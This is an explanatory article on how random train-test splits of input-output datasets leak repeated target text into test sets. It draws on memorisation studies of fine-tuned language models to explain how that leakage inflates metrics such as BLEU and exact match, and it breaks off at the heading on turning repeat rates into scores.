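# Memorised outputs in fine-tuned language models: how dataset splits leak identical text into test sets

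## What it means for a test output to repeat a training output

Developers often adapt a language model to a task by training it on pairs of inputs and outputs, then test it on pairs they held back. The held-back outputs are supposed to be new to the model, but in many datasets some of them also appear in the training data. This happens because several inputs can share the same output, and the usual way of splitting a dataset doesn't keep those pairs together.

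Suppose three people hear the sentence "The boat left the harbour before dawn" while a scanner records their brain activity. A researcher who wants to train a model to turn such recordings into text stores three rows, each with a different recording and the same sentence. A random split puts two rows in the training set and one in the test set. A search for duplicate rows finds nothing because the recordings differ, but the model has already trained on the test sentence. If it outputs that sentence, it may have decoded the recording, or it may have reproduced a memorised sentence with little help from the recording, and the score is the same either way. This example simplifies a case that *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes in real brain data.

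A target is the reference output that a model should produce. A test target is repeated if the same or nearly the same text is also a target in the training set; otherwise it is new. The repeat rate is the share of test items with a repeated target, which is 100 per cent in the example. A row-by-row split assigns each pair at random on its own. A grouped split would have put all three recordings of the boat sentence on the same side.

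### Pretraining, fine-tuning and teacher forcing

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. In practice, the model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text so far and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. Each new token therefore depends on the input and all the tokens generated before it.

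The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The first stage of training, pretraining, uses billions of tokens of running text. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a game in which a player guesses the next word of a hidden passage, learns the right word and continues from there. After a wrong guess, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable.

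Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller dataset made for a task, such as questions with their answers or pieces of code with their comments. In the usual form, the input only supplies context and the correction comes from the output tokens alone. For an input x with a target of tokens y₁ to y_T, training lowers the quantity

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability. So the targets are the text that fine-tuning pushes the model to produce. In the boat example, the same seven words serve as the correct answer twice in every pass through the training data.

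In teacher forcing, the tokens y₁ to yₜ₋₁ in the formula are the correct ones, regardless of what the model would have written. If the model gives "train" the highest probability after "The", the error adds to L, but the next prediction still starts from "The boat". *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) explains that this makes training faster and more stable. However, a model that always continues from correct text isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes how small early errors can compound once the model conditions on its own output. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds a subtler problem, which is that the correct prefix can reveal so much of what follows that the model learns to continue it without learning the early decision on which the rest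 depends.

A model in use has to run freely, predicting each token from its own earlier output, because the correct answer isn't available. In an evaluation the answer is available, and some researchers leave teacher forcing on, so the model predicts each token from the correct ones before it. Errors then cannot build up, and token-level scores rise. Repeated targets make this worse. A model that has trained on the sentence can supply "harbour" after "The boat left the" without using the recording. In a free-running test, it would at least have to reach the right sentence by itself. The same metric in two papers may therefore reflect tasks of very different difficulty, and readers have to check whether each evaluation used teacher forcing.

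### Training, validation and test sets

The training set determines the model's weights. Researchers use the validation set, also called the development set, to make choices that training leaves open, such as how long to train and which saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) to keep. For example, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, picked the checkpoint of one question-answering model by its score on a development set. The test set is for measuring the model after all these choices have been made. Yin and colleagues use a common split: 80 per cent of the data for training, 10 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for testing.

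Jurafsky and Martin require a test set to be unseen, meaning that the developer has not already trained on it. In a dataset of pairs, "unseen" could apply to the row, the input or the target. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) report in *Memorization vs. Generalization* that the common practice is to shuffle the instances and split them at random without regard to their wider context. This guarantees only that each test row is a separate entry from the training rows, and its input, target or both may still repeat training text. The validation set usually comes from the same shuffle, so it has repeated targets too, and they can affect the choice of model before testing, because picking the checkpoint with the best validation score will tend to favour the one that recalls best.

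A test score is meant to measure how well a model handles material it has not seen. This differs from memorisation, which is a model's ability to reproduce a text because it trained on that text. Elangovan and colleagues describe the extreme form of memorisation as a lookup table that answers only exact matches, and generalisation as the ability to handle inputs that differ from the table's entries. They add that memorising is not necessarily a disadvantage when there is enough varied training data. A system that picks among a company's forty stock replies will use the same forty replies in practice, so a test full of repeated targets is representative of its work. The boat sentence is different because a brain decoder would be of little use if it could only return sentences from its training set.

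### Exact match, BLEU and ROUGE

Exact match is the share of test items on which the output is identical to the target, or to one of several accepted targets. Most programs normalise both texts before comparing them. Lewis and colleagues convert them to lower case, remove punctuation and articles, and standardise the spacing. If the target is "The boat left the harbour before dawn.", the output "the boat left the harbour before dawn" scores 1 and "The boat left the port before dawn" scores 0.

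BLEU gives an output partial credit for matching part of a reference. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed it in *BLEU* (2002) as a cheap substitute for human judges of machine translation. It measures the fraction of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. With plain counting, an output that repeats "the" seven times would have a perfect single-word score of 7/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat". BLEU therefore clips each n-gram's count at the number of times it occurs in a single reference. "The" occurs twice in this one, so the precision falls to 2/7.

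The score combines the clipped precisions p₁ to p₄, for runs of one to four words, in a geometric mean:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a two-word output that matched the reference could have perfect precision. BP is 1 when c, the total length of the outputs, is greater than r, the total length of the references, and e^(1−r/c) otherwise. The output "The boat" would get a BP of about 0.08 against the seven-word boat sentence.

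If the earlier example, "The boat left the port before dawn", were the whole test set, six of its seven words would match, along with four of its six word pairs, two of its five triples and one of its four runs of four. The lengths are equal, so BP is 1, and BLEU comes to about 0.49. One reasonable synonym therefore roughly halves the score. *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026) lists this among the known limits of BLEU, which does not directly capture synonyms or paraphrase.

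In a real evaluation, BLEU adds up the counts over all test items before dividing, so long targets weigh more than short ones. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100. Papineni and colleagues note that few translations will score 1 unless they are identical to a reference, and that even a human translator will not necessarily score 1. A very high BLEU score on a task with many acceptable answers may reflect a good model, but it is also a reason to suspect memorisation.

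ROUGE is a family of measures that Chin-Yew Lin introduced for summaries in *ROUGE* (2004). The R stands for "recall-oriented", because the basic form of ROUGE measures how much of the reference is in the output, whereas BLEU measures how much of the output is in the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts word pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The output "The boat left before dawn" contains five of the seven words of the boat sentence, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 0.71. All five of its words are in the reference, so its precision is 1. Many papers report the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.83 here.

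These formulas compare the model's output with the target text and don't use the input or the training set, so a target recalled word for word gets a perfect score. A model that had memorised the sentence would score 1 on BLEU, while one that interpreted the recording correctly but wrote "port" would score 0.49.

### Near-duplicates and the copy baseline

Targets can also recur as near-duplicates, which are texts that differ only in small details by some stated measure of similarity. Elangovan and colleagues count the words in each text, leaving out very common ones, and compute the cosine between the two lists of counts, which is 1 when the remaining words occur in the same proportions. By this measure, the film reviews "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" match perfectly. The method is quick and finds simple overlaps well. Readers need to know the measure and the threshold to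 interpret any repeat rate that includes near-duplicates.

Inputs have near-duplicates too. Lewis and colleagues found the question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" on one side of a split and "who played pink in the movie the wall" on the other. For such a pair, a program can answer the test question without a generative model by finding the most similar training question and returning its answer. This kind of program is a copy baseline. Lewis and colleagues built two. One compares the questions' words, giving more weight to rare words, and the other compares vectors that a neural network computes from the questions.

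A copy baseline can only output targets from the training set, so all its exact matches on the test set are repeated targets. This makes it a useful comparison for a fine-tuned model, but it finds a repeated target only when the inputs are similar too. Two people's recordings of the same sentence may resemble each other less than one person's recordings of two different sentences. The baseline would then return the wrong sentence even though the right one is in the training set, so a low score does not show that a split has no repeated targets.

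### The same input, the same output, the same pair

"Overlap" between a training and a test set can refer to different things:

| What recurs | Example | Does deleting duplicate rows remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The input, with another output | One English sentence with two different French translations | No |
| The output, with another input | Two people's recordings of the boat sentence | No |
| The whole pair | One question and its answer, entered twice | Yes |

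The number of repeats can change a great deal depending on what counts as one. Each item in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) consists of two sentences and a condition for comparing them, and the paper reports five overlap counts, ranging from a single shared sentence to a complete shared item. Yin and colleagues likewise distinguish leakage of brain signals from leakage of text.

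Most checks look for recurring inputs or whole input-output pairs, for sensible reasons. One is that people mainly worry about leaked test questions, which *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) calls the canonical concern. Outputs are also hard to search for. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) looks for documents that contain all the input fields of a test item and ignores the output, because the same answer can appear as a number in one place and a text label in another. And in many tasks outputs are supposed to recur. A film-review classifier whose only targets are "positive" and "negative" will correctly have a repeat rate of 100 per cent, and short answers such as "India" or "2011" will recur in any large set of questions. A repeated target becomes a problem when the task is to compose a text and the target is long or specific enough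 that the model can reproduce it from memory instead of composing it.

Ways of checking for overlap that suit exams and classifiers work poorly for such tasks. Lewis and colleagues studied question sets with no exact duplicate questions across the splits, yet answers still recurred. Even a check that examines outputs can miss repeated answers. Zhang and colleagues measure overlap separately for the input and the reference answer, and report "likely overlap" only when at least 80 per cent of the tokens in each belong to matching runs of thirteen tokens. The boat sentence with a new recording would not meet this condition for the input, because the recording differs, or for the output, because a seven-word sentence has no run of thirteen tokens.

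### Overlap inside a dataset and contamination

Contamination is the wider term, covering test items that appear in any of a model's training data, including its pretraining data. Much of the literature focuses on pretraining data. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines contamination as any leaked information that gives a signal for the correct label of at least one test example, and places the leak in the pretraining data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) sorts cases by whether labels leaked or samples were reworded, and by whether they involve single items or whole datasets. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) objects that surveys usually require an overlap between training and evaluation data, and so omit answers that leak during testing. Zhang and colleagues prefer "train-test overlap", partly because they do not think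 overlap is always bad.

The practical difference is who holds the data. Zhang and colleagues describe an older arrangement in which the designer of an evaluation generally specified both the training and the test set. With large pretrained models, one party chooses the training data, often without releasing it, and another writes the test. Outsiders then have to infer any overlap from the model's behaviour. When a model is fine-tuned on a single dataset, the older arrangement still holds for the fine-tuning data. Whoever splits the dataset has every target on both sides, so they can count the exact repeats with a few lines of code and move rows before training starts.

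That count covers only the fine-tuning data. The researcher could put all three recordings of the boat sentence in the test set, which would make the sentence a new target by every definition above. But if the sentence came from a published novel, the pretraining data might still include it.

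## How fine-tuned models come to reproduce training text

A model can score on a repeated target by recalling it, but only if training has stored the text in the model's weights. This storage is a side effect of lowering the loss, not a deliberate step in fine-tuning.

### From a lower loss to an exact copy

Each time training reaches the boat sentence, it changes the weights slightly. Part of the change also helps the model predict other sentences, for example by making "harbour" more likely wherever boats come up, while the rest helps only with this sentence. Each further pass adds more of both, and the loss on the sentence keeps falling.

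Many evaluations generate text by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. This reproduces a training sentence exactly if the correct token ranks first at every position. A token with a probability above one half must rank first, so a loss below 0.69 (the negative natural logarithm of one half) on every token guarantees an exact copy. Greedy decoding can therefore copy text that random sampling would rarely reproduce. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding returns all 50 every time, while sampling tokens according to their probabilities returns all 50 about once in 200 attempts.

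Teacher forcing and free running produce the same output for a fully memorised text. If the correct token ranks first after every correct prefix, a free-running greedy model never makes a first mistake, so it keeps reproducing the text.

Training on other examples changes the same weights and can push the loss on a stored text back up. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied this during the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. It split the change in a sequence's loss into the effect of training on that sequence and the effect of everything else. For memorised sequences with more than five copies in the data, the rest of the training tended to reverse the drop in loss, so the model needed the extra copies to keep the loss low. The rest of the training had little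 of this effect on memorised sequences with five copies or fewer. The samples were small, at 32 sequences per group, but the results suggest why models memorise some texts after a few exposures and need many for others.

### The prefix test and recall from a task input

In the usual test for memorisation, a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training text, generates the next 50 by greedy decoding, and counts the text as memorised only if all 50 match the original. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists this as discoverable memorisation and cites work in which random sampling produced memorised text that greedy decoding had missed. This can happen when the correct token ranks second at a single position, because greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, while repeated sampling sometimes picks the correct one.

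The prefix test prompts a model with the opening of a text, which identifies what should follow. In a small dataset, "The boat left" might be enough to pick out one sentence. When a fine-tuned model is tested on a repeated target, its prompt is the task input, and it has to produce the target from the first token. A decoder that receives only a brain recording, for example, has to select the right sentence from all those it has stored. A model could therefore pass the prefix test and still return the wrong sentence for a new recording. It could also fail the prefix test but reproduce the target when given a task input, because fine-tuning always shows the target after an input, and the model may need one to recall it. Many targets are also shorter than 100 tokens, so the standard test cannot be applied to them.

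Models can recall text without seeing its opening words. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) got fine-tuned models to reproduce long passages of books from plot summaries, though the models had stored those books during pretraining. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested recall of fine-tuning targets directly. They gave three models the prompts they had trained on and measured, with teacher forcing, how often the top prediction was the correct next token of the training response. After 32 passes through the data, all three models were correct 100.0 per cent of the time. This test used the original prompts, but a repeated target in a test set comes with a new input, and how well a model recalls the target from that input will depend on the task.

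### One pass through a million sequences

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, measured how much a model memorises when it goes through its fine-tuning data only once. They fine-tuned models on one million sequences of 128 tokens from each of six domains and applied the 50-token prefix test. Some sequences were ones that the base model, before any fine-tuning, could already complete word for word. They left these out, so the rates reflect what fine-tuning added. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the rates were:

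| Dataset | Kind of text | Share of sequences memorised |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | General web text | 0.015% |
| PG-19 | Books | 0.053% |
| OpenWebMath | Mathematics | 0.31% |
| The Stack | Code | 2.56% |
| WildChat | Conversations with a chatbot | 4.09% |
| Enron | Company emails | 4.59% |

The highest rate is about 300 times the lowest, even though the model and training procedure were the same. To find out why, Borkar and colleagues first measured how easily the base model could learn each sequence. They trained the model for one step on a single sequence, recorded how far its loss fell, and then discarded the step. In code, mathematics, web text and books, the loss fell unusually far for 39 to 78 per cent of memorised sequences, compared with sequences that had a similar starting loss.

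Borkar and colleagues compared memorised and non-memorised sequences that were about equally easy to learn, and counted how often eight-token pieces of each continuation occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Among the fast-learned sequences in OpenWebMath, the median count was about 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the others. Among sequences learned at a moderate speed in WildChat, the medians were about 5,100 and 105. Enron was an exception for Pythia, probably because many of the emails share templates such as headers and disclaimers, but the memorised emails did have more repetition when the researchers counted 32-token pieces. Repetition can thus make a sequence easier to memorise even if the whole sequence occurs only once in a dataset, because the model also trains on its parts in other sequences, as often happens with templated text.

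Larger models memorised more. On three of the datasets, Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and found that the memorisation rate m grew with the number of parameters N roughly as

m ∝ N^b

with b at 0.39 for WildChat, 0.43 for The Stack and 0.83 for FineWeb. A model ten times as large would memorise about 2.5, 2.7 and 6.8 times as many sequences respectively. Five sizes don't fix the exponent precisely, and the 95 per cent interval for WildChat runs from 0.15 to 0.63. The 14-billion-parameter model also memorised 93 to 95 per cent of what the smallest one did, plus many other sequences. A developer who checks a small model for recall and then fine-tunes a large one on the same data should expect the problem to grow.

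These findings all concern running text. Borkar and colleagues did not study instruction tuning, in which a model trains on requests and responses, so their percentages do not estimate how many targets a task-specific model would recall.

### Earlier work on duplicates

Researchers had linked duplicated training text to copying before most work on fine-tuning. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word English sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a large collection of web pages. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on the original collection and on two deduplicated versions, then had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. When the model had been trained for one pass on the original data, 1.9 per cent of the tokens it generated were in runs of at least 50 tokens copied from the training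 set. For the models trained on deduplicated data, the share was between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. When prompted with the opening of a training text that had duplicates, the model trained on the original data reproduced the rest almost exactly more than 40 per cent of the time.

Lee and colleagues also found that 4.6 per cent of validation examples in C4 had a near-duplicate in the training set, as did 14.4 per cent in RealNews, a collection of news articles. They then measured the effect on existing models using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for better predictions. Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, had a perplexity of 10.1 on validation sentences with near-duplicates in its training data and 23.6 on the rest. They warned that such overlap also makes developers more likely to choose models that overfit.

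Later studies have built on the finding about duplicates. Borkar and colleagues found that shared fragments matter as well as whole copies, and that a pretrained model stores some texts much more easily than others. Lee and colleagues removed repeated text wherever they found it, whereas deleting duplicate rows from a dataset of pairs would leave both training copies of the boat sentence in place.

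### Repeated epochs

Fine-tuning datasets are often small, and developers commonly run several epochs, or passes through the data. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models on up to 5,000 samples for up to eight epochs. They counted a sample as memorised if the model, given a prefix of 12 to 20 tokens, reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly. Without any countermeasure, the average memorisation rate was 12.2 per cent for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, 21.8 per cent for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and 25.7 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

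These rates are far higher than those of Borkar and colleagues, but the two sets of results are only roughly comparable. Slack and Al Moubayed used more epochs, fewer samples and a continuation less than half as long, and their definition of memorisation includes text that the base model could already complete.

They also measured partial recall as the share of four-, five- and six-token runs that the output had in common with the true continuation, in any order. Samples that were about to become fully memorised usually scored higher in the preceding epoch than samples that never did, so models tend to reproduce parts of a text before they reproduce the whole. Because BLEU counts these partial matches, a repeated target could raise a BLEU score before an exact-match test detects any memorisation.

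Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before the validation perplexity or the task score reached its best value. Choosing the checkpoint with the best validation result therefore doesn't prevent memorisation. Slack and Al Moubayed instead tried stopping training when the average partial-recall score passed 20 per cent. This roughly halved memorisation but left task performance about 8 per cent below the best result.

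The effect of further epochs is easiest to see with text that cannot have been in a model's earlier training data. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write documents about invented people and events. They mixed these into ordinary web text, at 5 per cent of each training batch, and tested whether models could complete the last 50 tokens of each document. Exact matches increased with the number of epochs on the training documents but stayed near zero on held-out documents, so the matches were not simply due to predictable endings.

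The loss on held-out documents initially fell along with the training loss, then rose while the training loss kept falling towards zero. The models at first learned things that carried over to other documents, but later they mostly fitted the training documents more closely.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that validation loss fell to a lower minimum when the training set contained other documents about the same invented events as the validation set than when they held out whole events. If the validation set contained exact repeats of training text, the later rise in loss might not appear.

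### Differences between tasks

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of memorisation across fine-tuning tasks in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model, and prompted it with the first part of a training input. They then used a plagiarism detector to check whether the output matched the remaining text of any training input, counting paraphrases as well as exact copies. The match rate was 22.3 per cent for news summarisation, 8.3 per cent for medical dialogue, and below 1 per cent for reading comprehension, translation and sentiment classification.

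The model scored 14.0 per cent on the summarisation data before fine-tuning, which accounts for much of the summarisation figure. The starting rate for dialogue was only 1.6 per cent. To separate the effect of the task from that of the dataset, Zeng and colleagues also trained a summariser and a sentiment classifier on the same clothing reviews, and the summariser memorised more. They suggested that a summariser has to use most of its input, while a classifier can rely on a few words. The models' attention patterns, which indicate how much each input token contributes to an output token, were consistent with this explanation, as attention was spread out for summarisation and dialogue and concentrated for the other tasks.

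Slack and Al Moubayed found a much smaller gap. Their 2.8-billion-parameter model had a rate of 9.7 per cent on question answering, 12.6 per cent on summarisation and 14.3 per cent on instruction following. It is no longer safe to assume that question-answering models memorise almost nothing, although the newer study doesn't refute the older one, because the two used different models and tests.

Neither study measures recall of targets separately from recall of inputs. Zeng and colleagues looked only for leaked inputs, and a model that learns to output "positive" or "negative" is unlikely to write out a review. Slack and Al Moubayed took their test passages from anywhere in a training sample. One of their question-answering datasets has only "yes", "no" and "maybe" as answers, so a 20-token continuation from it must come from the input. A low memorisation rate for a task in either study is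 therefore weak evidence of whether a model fine-tuned for that task can recall its targets.

### When memorisation begins

Asked at which epoch a model began to memorise a given text, researchers can reach different answers from the same training run. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, showed this with strings from artificial languages, which a model cannot have seen in pretraining. They trained Mistral-7B on a dataset with three strings of different frequency and applied three measures. Each one dates the start of memorisation to the moment when the loss on a string falls below some level, but the levels differ:

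| Measure | Level the training loss must fall below | Order in which the strings crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Recollection | A fixed value, here 0.2 | Most frequent first (epochs 6, 10 and 12) |
| Counterfactual | The loss, at the same epoch, of a model trained without the string | Least frequent first |
| Contextual | The lowest loss that a model trained without the string ever reaches | Least frequent first |

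The order reverses because a frequent string shares many of its grammatical patterns with other strings. A model can learn much of it without training on it, so the loss has to fall further before the string counts as memorised under the last two measures. Contextual memorisation can never begin before counterfactual memorisation, because the lowest loss over all epochs cannot be higher than the loss at any single epoch.

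Suppose a model trained without the boat sentence has a lowest loss of 0.5 on it, and a model trained with the sentence has reached 0.3. The second model has begun to memorise the sentence according to the contextual measure, with a score of (0.5 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.4, but its loss is still too high to count as memorisation under the fixed threshold of 0.2. A model might also reach a loss of 0.1 on a stock phrase such as "Thank you for your message" without ever training on that exact text, and the fixed threshold would then count the phrase as memorised.

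The prefix test is closer to the recollection measure, because it applies the same standard to every text, however predictable. It is also strict, since a single wrong token makes a sequence fail. Eichin and colleagues found that at an early stage the top prediction was already correct for more than 80 per cent of the tokens in eventually memorised sequences, even though many of those sequences still failed the exact test. They also re-ran the test on sequences that earlier researchers had listed as memorised, and 10 to 20 per cent failed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

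For repeated targets, the contextual measure comes closest to measuring how much better the model does on a target because it trained on it, which is what a reader of a test score wants to know. It also takes the most computation, since in principle it requires training another model for each string, with that string left out. Ghosh and colleagues mostly avoided this extra training by substituting an unseen string of the same frequency.

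### Can memorisation be harmless?

Ghosh and colleagues found that at the epoch with the lowest loss on unseen strings, the models had already memorised some of their training strings, so some memorisation seems to come with learning a language well. Developers might reasonably object that memorisation doesn't matter if the model also does its job, and this finding gives that objection some support.

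Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned models on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. They kept the number of weight updates constant, varied how many different solutions the model saw, and then tested it on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), none of which came from the fine-tuning data. Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher after 128 epochs on 400 solutions than after one epoch on 51,200. During repeated training, the loss on held-out solutions rose substantially, which developers would normally take as a sign to stop. But accuracy on the new problems kept improving until the model had memorised its training responses almost perfectly, and then levelled off.

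Recalled answers cannot explain this gain, because a model that Kopiczko and colleagues trained only on solutions with wrong final answers did about as well as one trained on correct ones. Repeated training helped partly by teaching the model to finish its attempts. It finished only 24 per cent of them after one epoch, against 89 per cent after 32, and an unfinished attempt has no answer to mark. Kopiczko and colleagues regard the rest of the gain as an open problem.

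The benefit also had limits. The table gives the average accuracy of two of their models on the new problems, together with the share of training tokens they predicted correctly, at the same number of updates:

| Epochs | Olmo3-7B: new problems | Olmo3-7B: training tokens | Qwen3-4B: new problems | Qwen3-4B: training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 8.4% | 76.6% |
| 8 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 29.1% | 96.1% |
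| 32 | 38.8% | 100.0% | 22.9% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 38.4% | 100.0% | 12.4% | 100.0% |

Both models had complete recall from 32 epochs onwards. Olmo3-7B kept its accuracy on new problems, while Qwen3-4B lost almost half of its remaining accuracy on them.

Other experiments separate recall from performance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also trained models on a small set of outlines of their invented events, all structured the same way. The models memorised these faster than the varied documents and improved least on questions about the events. Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorise, and removed the riskiest 10 per cent before fine-tuning. On code, this cut the memorisation rate from 3.72 to 1.87 per cent. Across all the datasets they tried, accuracy on five general benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 points, so the models evidently did not need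 to recall those sequences to perform well.

Whether a model can reproduce its training data is therefore a separate question from whether it fails on new data, and the two need separate measurements. A test set full of targets repeated from the training data combines them in one score. Qwen3-4B could have scored highest on such a test after 128 epochs, even though it did worse on new problems at that point than after two epochs.

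## How a random split repeats outputs, and how far that raises a score

A row-by-row split can put the same target in both the training and test sets only if that target has more than one row. The number of repeated test targets therefore depends on how many rows each target has, and how much they raise the score depends on how well the model can recall them.

### How one target comes to have many rows

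The boat sentence had three rows because three people heard it. Datasets come to hold several rows per target in a number of ways:

- Several people or devices record the same text. For a Persian speech corpus, Amirivojdan, Nadiri and colleagues (2026), in *Neyshekar*, collected 62,279 recordings of 34,541 sentences.
- A program paraphrases or corrupts the inputs. Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, had three language models rewrite each of 487 paragraphs from one scientist's papers and trained a model to restore the original, so every paragraph has three rows.
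- A program matches many sources to one reference. Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, paired 1,833 code examples for the Oracle database with examples for PostgreSQL, another database, but the pairs use only 664 different PostgreSQL examples.
- People and programs reuse stock phrases. Developers attach a short message to each change they make to code, and the messages that Tao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models*, studied include ones as generic as "Fix typo".
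- A program cuts a long text into overlapping windows. If it cuts a transcript into 50-word windows that start 25 words apart, almost every word belongs to two targets.

Overlapping windows are easy to miss because no two targets are identical. In the transcript example, each window shares its first half with the window before it and its second half with the window after it. If 80 per cent of the windows go to training at random, 96 per cent of test windows have at least one neighbour in the training set. For the 64 per cent that have both neighbours there, the model has trained on every word of the target.

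*CoupleFlow* (2026) describes the same fault in a task with labels instead of text, where a decoder predicts from a brain recording which speaker a person is listening to. Some earlier decoders used a random split of half-overlapping windows. All the windows from one recording session had the same label, so a decoder could get the label right by recognising the session.

A longer target can also contain a shorter one. *KinyaMed* (2026) covers a corpus that a program generates from a list of written phrases. It points out that a model trained on the longer phrase has seen every character of the shorter one, although an exact-match check reports no leakage. The generator also dropped the final full stop from phrases written as whole sentences, so those phrases no longer matched the text generated from them. At that point, 57 of the 100 phrases ended in sentence punctuation.

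### The chance that a test target is repeated

Suppose a target has m rows, all with different inputs, and the split sends each row to the training set independently with probability t. A test row's target is new only if none of the other m − 1 rows went to training, which has probability (1 − t)^(m−1). So the chance that the target is repeated is

1 − (1 − t)^(m−1)

The boat sentence has three rows. If one is in the test set and t is 0.8, the probability that neither of the other two is in the training set is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the training set also contains the sentence 96 per cent of the time.

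| Rows per target | t = 0.6 | t = 0.8 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 99.8% | 99.99% |

When each target appears in two rows, a random split puts most test targets in the training set as well. With five rows per target, using a smaller training set has almost no effect on the share of test targets that are repeated. Many programs fix the size of the training set instead of assigning each row independently, but this barely changes that share in a dataset of ordinary size.

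Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) give the same formula in *Two Emojis of Difference* for their own benchmark, in which eight language models each summarised the same sentences in emojis. They had originally reported the probability that at least one sentence lands on both sides of the split. That probability is practically 100 per cent for any dataset with a hundred or more such sentences, so it does not show how serious the overlap is. The formula gives a more useful figure, the expected share of test rows with a match in training.

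The model also trains more often on targets that appear in more rows. If a target appears in five rows and one of them is in the test set, an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 of the others are in the training set, so the model trains on that target about 32 times over ten epochs.

Real datasets mix common and rare targets, so the average number of rows per target can be a misleading guide to the repeat rate. For example, two datasets could each have 100 targets and 200 rows. If every target in the first has two rows, an 80 per cent training share gives an expected repeat rate of 80 per cent. If the second has 90 targets with one row and ten with eleven, the expected repeat rate is 55 per cent, because nearly all of the 110 rows with common targets will have a match in training, but the 90 single rows cannot have one.

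Rows are spread very unevenly across the 664 targets in the dataset of Grynets and colleagues. Of these targets, 352 have a single row, while 28 have more than ten rows each and account for 517 rows in total. Targets with a single row make up 19 per cent of the data and cannot appear in both the training and test sets, so a random split should give a repeat rate of at most about 81 per cent. Grynets and colleagues put 60 per cent of the rows in the training set and found a repeat rate of 72 per cent. Counting each different test target once would have given a lower rate of 60 per cent (141 of 236), because common targets have more test rows. For a score averaged over rows, the relevant figure is the rate per row, 72 per cent.

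Splitting by a property other than the output text may not prevent this repetition. Amirivojdan and colleagues assigned whole speakers to the training, validation and test sets, so no voice is in more than one set. But different speakers had read the same sentences, and 63.8 per cent of the test recordings and 73.3 per cent of the validation recordings have a sentence that is also in the training set, even though the corpus averages only 1.8 recordings per sentence.

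### Why removing duplicate rows doesn't help

Deleting repeated inputs or input-target pairs doesn't remove rows that have the same target but different inputs, so m and the chance of a repeat stay the same.

Grynets and colleagues removed exact duplicates from both collections before pairing them, which cut 14,450 Oracle records to 1,834 and 156,465 PostgreSQL records to 9,041. The repeats arose during pairing, when the matching program chose the same PostgreSQL example for several Oracle examples. Automated tests checked that no pair or source was on both sides of the split, but they did not check for shared targets.

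Tao and colleagues studied CommitGen, an early dataset that pairs code changes with the messages describing them. They found that 29.13 per cent of the messages in the test set also occurred in the training set, but only 4.67 per cent of the pairs did. If those pairs were deleted from the test set, about 26 per cent of the remaining test messages would still occur in the training set.

### From the repeat rate to the score

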